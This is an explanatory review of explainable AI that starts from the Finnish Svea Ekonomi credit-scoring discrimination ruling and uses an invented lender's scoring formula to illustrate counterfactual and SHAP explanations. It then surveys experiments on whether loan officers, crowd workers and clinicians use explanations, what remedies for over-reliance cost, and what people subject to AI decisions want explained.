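# Who explanations of AI decisions should serve: end users, proxies or auditors

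## What counts as an explanation of an AI decision, and who can receive one?

An explanation of an AI decision is an account of why a system produced a particular output, or of how it produces outputs in general. Banks, hospitals, insurers and public offices use AI systems to score, sort and recommend, and many of the models inside them are too large for anyone to understand by reading them. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that develops methods for producing explanations and studies what people do with them. Researchers have developed many methods but haven't settled who the explanations should serve. A doctor, a patient, the patient's lawyer and a regulator may all ask about the same output, and an explanation that helps one of them can be useless to another.

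### The Svea Ekonomi case

In July 2015, a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties from a thinly populated part of Finland tried to buy building materials online on credit. The finance company Svea Ekonomi AB turned him down. He had no record of missed payments, so he asked why. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the company first replied that it did not have to justify its decision, and then that it had based the decision on a statistical rating from a credit scoring service.

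He also believed that his address had decided the outcome. He complained to Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman. According to the Ombudsman, the Finnish news outlet MTV Uutiset reported in February 2017, Svea had said it based the decision solely on payment statistics for the area where he lived. The company's country manager, Pasi Väre, disputed this and suggested that poor communication with the customer had caused a misunderstanding. A year later, Väre told MTV Uutiset that the company had explained the decision badly and that residence was one factor among several.

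The applicant learned of the other factors only because the Ombudsman, a public authority that can demand information from a company under threat of a fine, investigated for more than a year. Neither Svea's records nor the credit register contained anything negative about him, and nobody at the company had looked at his income. The scoring system awarded points based on the share of each group that had a bad credit record, so men got fewer points than women and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. It scored this applicant on his sex, age, first language and place of residence. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish. *What to explain when explaining is difficult?* (Asghari, Birner and colleagues, 2021) adds that an urban address would also have been enough. AlgorithmWatch attributes the system to an outside provider, while *Formalising Anti-Discrimination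 Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2024) describes it as the company's own.

The Ombudsman took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal, which prohibited the practice on 21 March 2018 and backed its order with a conditional fine of 100,000 euros. The tribunal accepted that checking creditworthiness is a legitimate aim. According to Sargeant and Magnusson, it held that lenders must look at the person's own credit history, income and assets, and may not rely solely on models of how other people behave. Svea said it would appeal but never did. In a statement on the website of Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, the Ombudsman called this the first legal decision on discrimination in automated credit granting and said that, as far as her office knew, other lenders scored applicants similarly. FIN-FSA, the Finnish financial supervisor,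 later cited the decision when it reminded banks of the law on discrimination in lending.

Another person complained about Svea to a separate Finnish authority, the Data Protection Ombudsman, over the personal data used to assess creditworthiness and the right to inspect it. According to EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019), the Ombudsman ordered the company to tell the complainant the logic behind its automated decisions, the role of that logic in the credit decision, and the consequences. The Ombudsman also found the company's standard notices too vague for an applicant to understand the grounds for a decision.

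### Kinds of explanation

An invented lender makes it easier to keep the main kinds of explanation apart. It computes a score from three facts about an applicant, with income and debt in thousands of euros:

Score = 0.5 × income − 0.3 × debt − 8 if the applicant lives in a rural area

The lender approves applicants who score at least 10. An applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 10 and a rural address scores 15 − 3 − 8 = 4, so the lender refuses.

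A *global explanation* describes how a system behaves overall. This lender's formula is a complete global explanation. It applies to every applicant, and anyone who reads it can see that the lender marks down all rural applicants. A *local explanation* accounts for one decision, in this case why one applicant scored 4.

A *counterfactual explanation*, one of several forms of local explanation, identifies a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. Two are true of this applicant. With an income of 42 the score would have been 21 − 3 − 8 = 10, and with an urban address it would have been 15 − 3 = 12. Paying off all the debt would not change the decision by itself, since it would raise the score only to 7. An applicant who hears about the income will probably think of earning more and applying again, while one who hears about the address may think of making a complaint. A lender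 that has to give only one reason can choose between them.

A *feature attribution* gives each input a share of the responsibility for the output, measured against a point of comparison usually called a baseline. Suppose the baseline is an applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 10 and an urban address, who scores 17. The refused applicant scores 13 points lower, and the attribution divides those 13 points among the inputs.

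| Input | Baseline applicant | Refused applicant | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 30 | −5 |
| Debt | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Address | urban | rural | −8 |
| Score | 17 | 4 | −13 |

Debt gets a share of zero even though it lowered the applicant's score by three points, because it lowered the baseline applicant's score by the same amount. A different baseline would give different shares.

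Subtraction is enough for a plain sum like this one. Most machine-learning models are harder to explain because the effect of one input depends on the others. SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), a widely used attribution method, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. In outline, it changes the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, records how far the output shifts at each change, and averages each input's shifts over every possible order. Suppose the lender deducted the 8 points only from rural applicants with incomes under 35. The refused applicant would still score 4. If income changes first, it lowers the score by 5 points, and the address then lowers it by 8. If the address changes first, the score stays the same, because a rural applicant with an income of 40 keeps the 8 points. The drop in income then lowers the score by all 13.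 Averaging gives −9 to income and −4 to the address. The shares still add up to −13, but the address now has the smaller share.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs the model on each, and fits a much simpler model to the results. The simple model's weights serve as the explanation, which holds only for similar cases.

Both methods are *post-hoc*, meaning that a separate procedure computes the explanation after the decision instead of reading it directly from the model. A SHAP attribution for one applicant is both local and post-hoc. The invented lender needs neither method because people can read its formula, but a neural network has nothing comparable to read. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) describes how the symbolic expert systems of the late 1970s and 1980s could produce a trace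 of their steps, though developers often found the traces hard to interpret and users could make little of them. So being able to read a model directly does not guarantee that anybody understands it. Post-hoc explanations can look just like accounts of a model's inner workings, so Preece and colleagues want recipients to know when they are looking at an approximation.

Examples can also serve as explanations. Preece and colleagues show a traffic-camera image that a model classified as congested between two training images, one that the model rated slightly less likely to show congestion and one slightly more likely. They note that subject-matter experts have traditionally liked this form. The hypothetical lender could do the same by showing the applicant's file beside the file of a similar applicant who got the loan.

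### The possible recipients

At least six kinds of people might want an explanation from the invented lender.

| Recipient | Who that is | At the invented lender | A question they might bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Uses an AI output to decide or act | The loan officer who sees the 4 | Can I rely on this score? |
| Decision subject | The person the decision is about | The refused applicant | What would get me the loan, and was the refusal fair? |
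| Proxy | Receives an explanation in order to act for a decision subject, or to explain the decision to them | A debt adviser | Are there grounds for a challenge? |
| Auditor | Examines the system across many decisions, independently of those who run it | A regulator | Does the lender refuse rural applicants who would have repaid? |
| Overseer | Watches the system in use, with power to stop or override it; may itself be an AI system | A risk manager who can suspend automatic refusals | Has anything changed since last month? |
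| Developer | Builds or maintains the system | The analyst who set the 8-point deduction | Why did the score go wrong here? |

One body can be both a proxy and an auditor. Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman acted as a proxy when her office took up one man's complaint, and as an auditor when it established how the scoring method treated men and Finnish speakers in general. The two roles required different explanations. Asghari and colleagues argue that a refused applicant gains little from a global explanation and needs to know whether this particular decision contained a legally relevant error. In the Svea case, a local counterfactual was enough to show that the man was refused credit because of his sex, but showing that the method lowered every man's score required examining the method itself.

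Richard Tomsett and colleagues drew up an earlier list in *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018), arguing that it makes sense to call a system interpretable only if you say to whom. As Preece and colleagues summarise it, the list has six roles: the creators of a system, its operators, the executors who make decisions based on its outputs, the decision subjects, the data subjects whose personal data trained it, and examiners such as auditors or ombudsmen. A loan officer who makes decisions based on a score is an operator in the table above but an executor in this list. Proxies have no role of their own, and an ombudsman counts as an examiner even when acting for one person. In the Svea case, the data subjects were the men, Finnish speakers and rural residents whose unpaid bills lowered the score of a man who had no unpaid bills himself.

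Preece and colleagues instead sort people into four groups by motive: developers, who want to test and debug; theorists, who want to understand how neural networks work; ethicists, who want assurance that a system is fair and accountable; and users, who want help deciding whether to act on an output or justifying what they did. They suggest that developers and theorists mostly ask whether the system was built correctly, and so favour methods that expose its inner workings, while users and ethicists ask whether it is the right system to have, and get more from post-hoc explanations. They admit that this risks overgeneralising. They also observe that developers, theorists and ethicists produce the vast majority of the writing on explainability, and that users generally produce none.

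Their user community is broad: in their example of an insurer that prices policies with an AI tool, it includes the staff who operate the tool, the company's director and the clients who buy the policies. Much of the literature uses "end user" just as broadly, which obscures the difference between people who work with a tool's decisions and people who are subject to them. A loan officer may see hundreds of scores a month, can open the rest of the file, and may have the power to overrule a score. She mainly needs an explanation to help her notice when a score is wrong. The applicant sees one score, has no file to compare it with, and needs a way to get a different result or a reason to dispute this one. "An income of 42 would have been enough" is useful to the applicant but gives the officer almost no help in judging whether a score of 4 is a fair estimate of the risk.

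In *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021), Harini Suresh and colleagues argue that lists of roles conflate what people know with what they need. For example, an auditor might want the case-by-case detail that designers reserve for engineers, without having an engineer's training. They add that the lists allow one person to hold several roles but still treat the roles as fairly static. Both points are fair, but a person's role also indicates what they can do with an explanation, which their expertise does not. A statistician who applies for a loan, for instance, cannot approve it herself.

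### Who has received explanations in practice

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, studied who was getting explanations of AI decisions. They interviewed two groups, totalling roughly fifty people from about thirty organisations. The first group was around twenty data scientists in technology and financial services whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. The second was around thirty people at about twenty organisations, most of them members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works on good practice. The interviewers asked the second group whether they used explanations, of what type, for which audience and in what setting.

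Engineers were the main audience. They used explanations to debug models and check them before release, and feature attribution was by far the most popular technique. Of the eight deployments the paper tabulates, five served machine-learning engineers. The other three served loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators, who are all operators. None served borrowers or policyholders, even though Bhatt and colleagues chose to study local explanations because they considered them typically the most relevant kind for end users. None of their interviewees reported deploying global explanations.

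The term "end user" is also ambiguous in this study. Bhatt and colleagues define an end user as a person who consumes a model's output or makes a decision based on it, which includes the loan officer. Elsewhere they write of end users "affected by the model", which suggests the borrower, and they class loan officers as domain experts. Their main finding, that most deployments were not for end users, is therefore better supported for decision subjects than for operators.

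The sample was small, and about half of the second group were research scientists or engineers, who would know their own uses of explanations best. But organisations that join a body for good practice seem more likely than most to have tried explanations on the public, so their failure to do so is harder to attribute to indifference.

The interviewees gave practical reasons. Explanations often conflicted with the judgement of domain experts, in part because models pick up correlations with no causal basis, and some firms had a human expert check each explanation before a user saw it. Some explanations took too long to compute in real time, and some risked leaking private information about the data behind the model. Counterfactuals whose changes could happen in the real world were hard to find. Data scientists without tools still reported demand for explanations. One company wanted to show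 customers the reasons for its underwriting decisions, and another needed explanations to answer complaints.

Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, divide the people involved in interpretability work into builders, breakers and consumers of models. They found that what counts as interpretable depended on a practitioner's role in the organisation and on negotiation with the others.

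The interviews by Bhatt and colleagues are more than six years old, so they are weak evidence about who receives explanations in 2026. Asghari and colleagues found much the same pattern in research in 2021. Studies concentrated on developers and expert users such as doctors, and typically left out lay users and the organisations that represent them. That finding covers only what researchers studied, and firms may have moved faster or slower. Chatbots have since widened the audience in one respect, because anyone who asks a chatbot for its reasons gets a reply, though no engineer checks it first.

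## Do busy people use the explanations they are given?

In the deployments that Bhatt and colleagues tabulated, all the explanations went to either engineers or operators. Operators read an AI output in the middle of other work and then have to make a decision. Since about 2020, researchers have run experiments to test whether explanations help operators notice which outputs to reject.

An explanation may not help an operator because she doesn't look at it, or because she looks at it and then decides as she would have anyway. It may also make her trust the system more without making her decisions more accurate. Displaying it more prominently might get her to look, but could make her decisions worse if the explanation is persuasive and the output is wrong.

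Most of the experiments measure over-reliance, usually as the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accept.

### Why ignoring an explanation can be reasonable

Reading an explanation takes time and adds to an operator's cognitive load, the demand that a task makes on her limited attention and working memory. Accepting the output takes almost no effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh such costs against the benefit of getting the answer right, often without being aware of it. On this view over-reliance is a choice, and it should change when the costs and benefits change. They set the idea out in words, but a simple inequality captures the core of it. Checking an output pays only if:

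chance that the AI is wrong × chance that checking reveals the error × loss from a missed error > cost of checking

Suppose the loan officer at the invented lender gets a wrong score for one applicant in ten, reading the explanation would expose six out of ten wrong scores, and each wrong score she lets through gives her 20 minutes of rework. Reading the explanation then saves her an average of 0.1 × 0.6 × 20 = 1.2 minutes per applicant. If it takes 2 minutes to read, she loses an average of 0.8 minutes per applicant.

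She would break even if the explanation took 1.2 minutes to read, or if a wrong score wasted about 33 minutes of her time. Making the explanation more revealing would not by itself save her time overall, because even one that exposed every wrong score would save 0.1 × 1 × 20 = 2 minutes, which is how long it takes to read.

This sum includes only the officer's time. A wrong score may also lead to an applicant being refused a loan. If that loss is equivalent to five hours, the total loss is 320 minutes, and reading the explanation saves 0.1 × 0.6 × 320 = 19.2 minutes for 2 minutes' work. Skipping it can therefore make sense for the officer and still be bad for the people she decides about. Telling her to be more careful does not change what she gains or loses.

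The inequality is a simplification. It leaves out the risk that checking will lead her to reject a correct score, and the option of checking without the explanation, by opening the file and judging the applicant herself. Vasconcelos and colleagues emphasise that option. In their account, an explanation changes behaviour only when checking takes less effort with it than without it. They suspect that many earlier experiments found no benefit because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. In one of them, people had to judge the calories in a photographed meal, and the explanation listed separate ingredients whose calories they had to guess and add up.

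### Explanations that make errors easy to see

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes. Crowd workers saw a maze with four possible exits and a suggestion from a simulated AI, which was right 80% of the time. People working alone in pilot studies were right 83.5% of the time, so following the AI blindly offered no advantage. Some participants also saw a highlighted line from the start to the exit the AI suggested. When the AI was wrong, the line ran through a wall, so participants could spot the mistake by following it.

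The researchers ran five studies with 731 people in all. The first, with 340 people, varied the size of the maze. On a 10 × 10 grid the line made no difference to over-reliance, presumably because people could solve the maze themselves. On a 25 × 25 grid people accepted more wrong suggestions when they saw only the AI's answer, but the line still made no reliable difference. On a 50 × 50 grid the line reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy.

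The form of the explanation also mattered. When people got written directions ("left, up, right" and so on) instead of the line, they over-relied about as much as they did with no explanation. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw that version. A bonus of 50 cents per correct maze, instead of one cent, reduced over-reliance among 114 participants. In the last study, 76 people could give up part of their pay for an explanation. They gave up more in medium mazes than in easy ones, and more for the highlighted line than for written directions.

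This is good evidence that explanations can help an operator, but the case is unusually favourable because a line through a wall proves that the suggestion is wrong. The attribution for the invented lender's refused applicant, −5 for income and −8 for address, can't show whether the refusal was wrong, since it would be the same whether or not the applicant would have repaid. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP values and similar explanations do not necessarily show whether an output is right. They also point out that the stakes were low and that some participants enjoyed the mazes, but few people would enjoy reviewing loan files.

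### Predicting the AI's answer and making the decision

Some tests of explanations hide the problem because they force people to read the explanations. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, used the same material in two tasks. Participants saw photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. It was right 75% of the time. Its explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

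In one experiment, 183 people had to predict the AI's answer, which they could hardly do without studying the explanation. In the other, 102 people made the judgement about fat themselves and could ignore anything the AI showed them. Of the people predicting the AI's answer, 62% preferred the AI that showed similar meals, while 63% of those who made the real decision with explanations preferred the one that listed ingredients. But when the AI was wrong, people making the real decision got only 48% of answers right with ingredient lists, compared with 63% with similar meals. A lender that chose a format by asking its loan officers which one they liked could easily pick the one that lets more of the AI's errors through.

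Buçinca and colleagues also asked 11 people to do the real task while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the explanations that showed similar meals, as the people predicting the AI's answer had. The researchers suspect that having to talk made participants analyse explanations they would otherwise have skimmed. If so, staff who think aloud in a usability session for a new tool will read its explanations more closely than they would in ordinary work.

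The same experiment gives some evidence for explanations. People who saw them got 74% of the real decisions right, compared with 68% for people who saw only the AI's recommendation and 46% for people who had no AI. The group that saw only recommendations had just 19 people, but the researchers repeated both experiments and report the same main results.

### More agreement without more accuracy

A gain like that is hard to interpret when the AI is more accurate than the people it assists, because agreeing with it more often will raise their score whether or not they have understood anything. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed earlier studies in which explanations had improved people's accuracy, and found that the AI alone would have done better in every case they tabulated. In one study, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 51% on their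 own and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone scored 87%.

So they set up a fairer test, with an AI about as accurate as the people. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers for three tasks: judging whether reviews were positive or negative, with one set of beer reviews and one of book reviews, and answering logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions right. For the reviews, participants earned extra pay if their accuracy passed 90%, which they could not do by copying the AI. Everyone who worked with the AI saw its recommendation and a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation.

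The AI helped, but the explanations added no measurable benefit. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence score, and 88% when the most influential words were also highlighted. In case the automatic highlights were poor, one of the researchers also picked out the most telling phrases by hand for the reviews, but this brought no significant improvement either.

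The averages combine two opposing effects. Explaining the AI's preferred answer tended to raise people's accuracy when the AI was right, but on beer reviews and LSAT questions it lowered their accuracy when the AI was wrong. These effects can cancel out. As an invented example, suppose an explanation raises accuracy by 2 percentage points on the 84 reviews in every 100 that the AI gets right, and lowers it by 10 points on the other 16. People gain 1.68 correct answers and lose 1.6, so their overall accuracy barely changes, but they miss more of the AI errors they were there to catch.

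Book reviews were an exception, where the explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews without help, and Bansal and colleagues think participants who had seen a few obvious mistakes learned to rely on the AI less.

The LSAT explanations were arguments of no more than two sentences. One of the researchers adapted the arguments for the correct answers from a preparation book and wrote a supporting argument for each of the other options. When the AI picked the wrong answer, participants therefore read a competent argument for it, and more of them got the question wrong than when they saw only a confidence score. Although a person wrote these explanations, this task is the most relevant of the three to current systems, because chatbots can now produce such an argument for almost any answer.

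Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that these results arose because judging a review was too easy for an explanation to save any effort, while the LSAT arguments were too hard to follow. Both suggestions are plausible, but if either an easy task or a difficult explanation can account for a failure, almost any disappointing result will fit unless somebody measures the effort of checking beforehand. Their study of how much pay people would give up for an explanation is a step towards such a measure, but nobody has yet used it to predict how, say, loan officers will respond to explanations.

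### Clinicians who receive bad advice

Crowd workers earning a few dollars may try less hard than professionals, and they know less. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised study of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They first diagnosed two patients without AI, with a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They then diagnosed six patients with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations.

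| Model | Change from baseline without explanation | Change from baseline with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw explanations did 2.3 points better than those who did not, with a 95% confidence interval of −2.7 to 7.2. A modest benefit is therefore possible, but even a 7.2-point gain would be well below the 11.3 points that clinicians lost with the biased model.

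The explanations were heat maps, which marked the parts of the X-ray that the model had relied on. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the University of Michigan's account of the study, Malcom and Smith describe a biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat map highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. This could point to the error, as the line through the maze wall did, but it was harder to interpret. A clinician who sees highlighted bones has to know what a heat map represents, realise that the model is responding to age, and then discount its prediction. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. In terms of the inequality, the chance that checking reveals the error was low, however carefully people looked.

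*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a similar result. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI's prediction, and then with a map of the pixels behind the prediction. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% and then to 88.5%, but the last increase was not statistically significant. This is one of only eight studies in the review, 15.7% of the total, rated as having a low risk of bias. Another of the eight is a survey in which 97 clinicians rated heat maps as highly understandable and trustworthy. Given the experiment with the meals, such ratings are weak evidence that the maps improve diagnoses.

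These results don't show whether the clinicians looked at the explanations. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, put eye-tracking glasses on 19 intensive-care doctors in a hospital's simulation suite. The doctors examined a mannequin, read the charts, and told a nurse what doses of fluid and a drug for circulation to give. A screen then showed them an AI recommendation, which was sometimes unsafe, and four explanations, and they could change the doses.

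The doctors did look at the explanations, 3.3 to 6.1 times as much as chance would predict from the space the explanations took up in their view. They also looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations against 704 for safe advice, but nearly all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, and the sample of 19 was too small to show whether that difference was real. How useful the doctors said an explanation was did not correlate with how much they had looked at it.

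*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, which also reports a physical simulation, describes the same pattern of attention. Physicians stopped unsafe recommendations more often than safe ones, but they let some unsafe ones through, and a colleague's intervention could persuade a minority of them to follow unsafe advice. The doctors seem to have become suspicious because a dose looked wrong, and then examined it more closely. If that's right, experienced operators may reject bad advice without getting much help from the explanation beside it.

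Some results are more encouraging. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* reports that people reading chest X-rays with an AI go back to the image when they can verify the explanation, which fits the maze studies. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a gain in accuracy, but all the advice in that study was correct, so an explanation that only made people more compliant would have produced the same gain.

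Much of this evidence is several years old. The experiments with crowd workers date from 2020 to 2022, and Jabbour and colleagues finished collecting their data in January 2023. AI models have since become more accurate at many tasks, and the inequality suggests that this makes operators less inclined to check. If the invented lender's scores were wrong in one case out of fifty instead of one in ten, reading an explanation would save the loan officer 0.02 × 0.6 × 20 = 0.24 minutes, or about 14 seconds, though the remaining errors would matter just as much to the applicants.

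### What the remedies cost

If people won't engage with explanations unprompted, a designer can try to make them. In medicine, checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt quick judgements. Psychologists call such devices cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, adapted the idea to AI advice in an experiment with 199 crowd workers, who had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a photographed meal and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time suggested what to swap.

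Some participants saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs. They had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion, make their own decision first and then revise it, or wait 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the table groups them.

| Measure | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Forcing designs |
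|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Agreed that the system was complex (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Designs that forced people to think reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48%, but they did not make people significantly more accurate overall than an ordinary explanation did. On a stricter measure, which required the best replacement as well as the right ingredient to remove, over-reliance fell from 30% to 26%, and the drop was not significant. Even with forcing, people did far worse when the AI was wrong than those who had never seen its suggestions. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the designs also made people less willing to accept correct advice.

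If the 30-second wait works as well as the three designs did together, it lowers over-reliance by 16 points. In 100 decisions by an AI that is wrong a quarter of the time, that prevents four wrong acceptances and adds 50 minutes of waiting, or 12.5 minutes for each one prevented. At the invented lender only one score in ten is wrong, so the same 50 minutes would prevent 1.6 wrong acceptances, which is about 31 minutes for each. That is more than the 20 minutes of rework that a wrong score causes the officer, though much less than the applicant loses. Asking the officer to decide before she sees the score takes even longer, because she then does the whole job herself, and saving that work is probably one reason the lender bought the system.

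Dislike of these designs seems to be a smaller obstacle than it first appears. Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Participants did find the forcing designs more complex, but their ratings were only slightly lower for trust (3.72 out of 5 against 3.91) and for wanting to use the designs often (3.62 against 3.78), and neither difference was significant. The stronger pattern was that people who liked and trusted a system more did worse when its advice was wrong.

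The benefits also varied with need for cognition, a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of correct answers on the stricter measure from 2% to 11% among high scorers, while the rise from 3% to 6% among low scorers was not significant. Both groups improved by similar amounts at the simpler task of finding the right ingredient. Vasconcelos and colleagues looked for a similar divide in their hardest mazes and found none, so it is too early to say that forcing designs favour one type of employee.

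Showing explanations only on request seems less intrusive, since operators who want one can open it and the rest can carry on. The meal experiment does not quite test this, because its button hid the AI's suggestion as well as the explanation, so anyone who wanted to rely on the AI had to click first. Commercial tools can just as easily show the recommendation and put only the explanation behind a link. On the cost-benefit account, the two designs should have opposite effects. Hiding the recommendation means relying on it takes slightly more effort, while hiding only the explanation adds a click to checking and leaves acceptance as easy as before.

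Shorter explanations take less time to read, but whether they help depends on what gets cut. In one version of the maze, the highlighted line stopped at the wall instead of continuing to the exit. The 16 people who saw this version over-relied less than people with no explanation, but did not clearly differ from those who saw the full line. In a pilot study, Bansal and colleagues compared highlighting only the words that supported the AI's answer with highlighting the words for both sides. The shorter, one-sided version increased reliance on wrong recommendations more than the two-sided version did, presumably because it removed evidence that might have made people hesitate.

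Asking operators to check fewer outputs may be more promising. On both sets of reviews, Bansal and colleagues split the 50 examples at the AI's median confidence. The AI was wrong on 7 of the 25 reviews where it was less confident and on only 1 of the 25 where it was more confident. At those error rates, reading the explanation for a low-confidence score would save the loan officer 0.28 × 0.6 × 20 = 3.36 minutes, more than the 2 minutes she would spend reading it. For a high-confidence score, it would save only 0.48 minutes. The researchers tried a similar approach, showing the counter-evidence only when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but they were no more accurate overall. Some may have sensed that the AI was wrong without being able to work out the right answer, and the counter-evidence never appeared for the one review that the AI got wrong with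 high confidence.

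## What can an explanation do for the person the decision is about?

Reading explanations can take the loan officer at the invented lender more time than it saves her, but the applicant has much more to lose from a wrong score. He also knows things about himself that nobody at the lender knows. Suppose the lender's records still show the rural address he left last year. The attribution gives −8 for address, and neither the officer nor an auditor would notice anything odd. The applicant would spot the mistake, and with the right address he would score 12 and get the loan.

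The simplest reason to explain a decision to the person it is about is to help them notice errors. An explanation can also help them challenge the decision before someone who can change it (contestation), or learn how to get a different result next time. Some people also think an institution owes reasons to anyone whose life it affects, whatever that person does with them.

### What people say they want

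*A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues, 2020) describes five workshops in which all of these reasons came up. The researchers, most of them from Google and the market research firm Ipsos, met 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States in late 2019. In each three-hour workshop, participants saw a presentation on machine learning and then discussed imaginary systems for diagnosing strokes, screening job applicants, scoring credit and recognising faces for the police. For each use, they chose between three versions of the system, which mainly traded accuracy against explanations, appeals or oversight.

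American participants called the explanation the foundation of an appeal, and one pointed out that an explanation might also show there was no reason to appeal. Others wanted to know how to raise a credit score or which criteria they had missed for a job. A German participant worried that if every employer used the same AI, a thousand applications would get the same answer, and an applicant who was never told why could do nothing about it.

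But people didn't want explanations for everything. Several saw no need for one when a camera had caught a car running a red light. For strokes, many preferred accuracy to an explanation, and a Finnish participant said a good explanation is little comfort "if you're already in a casket". People's preferences also depended on whether they could act on the information and whether they would get another chance. One American didn't expect to understand an explanation of a credit score, and chose the most accurate system as long as they could still appeal.

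Some participants wanted what Woodruff and colleagues call negotiability, the chance to ask a decision-maker to go beyond the official criteria. No explanation provides that chance. One participant gave the example of a child who falls out of a tree and leaves the family with huge medical bills. The credit score may be correct by its own rules, but the parent still wants someone to make an exception, and an explanation would only confirm that the rules don't allow one.

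The workshop participants reacted to hypothetical cases, and the exercise pushed them to choose between accuracy and explanation. The workshops are therefore better evidence of why people want explanations than of how many want them.

In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) let people ask the questions instead. They interviewed 24 people with little or no experience of AI. Nine were professionals such as job counsellors and care workers, and the rest were mostly job-seekers and retired people. Each person had to vote on adopting one of two systems, either an algorithm that Austria's public employment service had planned to use to score job-seekers' prospects or a wristband that detects when an older person falls. Participants could question the interviewer for 15 minutes unaided and for another 15 with a list of questions drawn from AI practitioners.

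| Subject of the questions | Number asked |
|---|---|
| How the system itself works, including its inputs, outputs and errors | 187 |
| How people and organisations would use it | 89 |
| Its background, including its purpose and who is responsible | 69 |
| The data behind it | 43 |

The totals overstate people's interest in the mechanism, because many of the technical questions came up only once participants had the list. Participants did ask about one technical subject mostly unprompted, which was the personal features a system considers and why. Nearly all of these 31 questions were about the employment algorithm. Another 18 questions were about why anyone wanted to use the systems. People who saw high risks tended to ask about intentions, while those who saw low risks asked more about how the systems worked. One job-seeker wanted to see the results of any analysis about them and asked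 whether there was a right of appeal.

After hearing the answers, four people said they understood the system better, six said less well, and most reported no change. A drop isn't necessarily bad, since one participant explained that the conversation had shown how little he or she understood. But nine people became more confident in their vote, and the gains in confidence did not correspond to the gains in understanding. Few decision subjects will get half an hour with a well-prepared person who answers whatever they ask. Even with this help, some participants wanted to know how the interviewer would vote, and others said they probably wouldn't take an interest in the system if someone used it on them.

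### Reasons that justify a decision

In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2026) argue that most explanations answer the wrong question. They distinguish descriptions of how a system reached an output from justifications, which give the norms and values behind its use. People tend to see a decision system as expressing the intentions of the institution behind it, so they want to know why the institution thinks it is right to decide this way.

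At the invented lender, "your rural address lowered your score by 8 points" is a description. A justification would have to say why the lender thinks an address should count against anyone, and what critics say in reply. The Svea case was about justification, because the tribunal objected to the scoring method itself. Svea could have described its scoring perfectly and still lost. But the applicant also needed the description, since nobody could object to the system's use of sex and language before learning of it.

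Kolářová and Schmude want justifications that present several points of view, invite challenge and suit the relationship between the institution and the reader. They mock up two for the Austrian employment algorithm. One gives arguments for and against the claim that a wrong classification could harm a job-seeker, and the other lists the ethical principles that the institution claimed to follow. They report no test of either on decision subjects. They acknowledge that an institution can tune a justification to satisfy its readers while the system discriminates against them, so they want descriptions alongside justifications, as evidence that the institution does what it claims.

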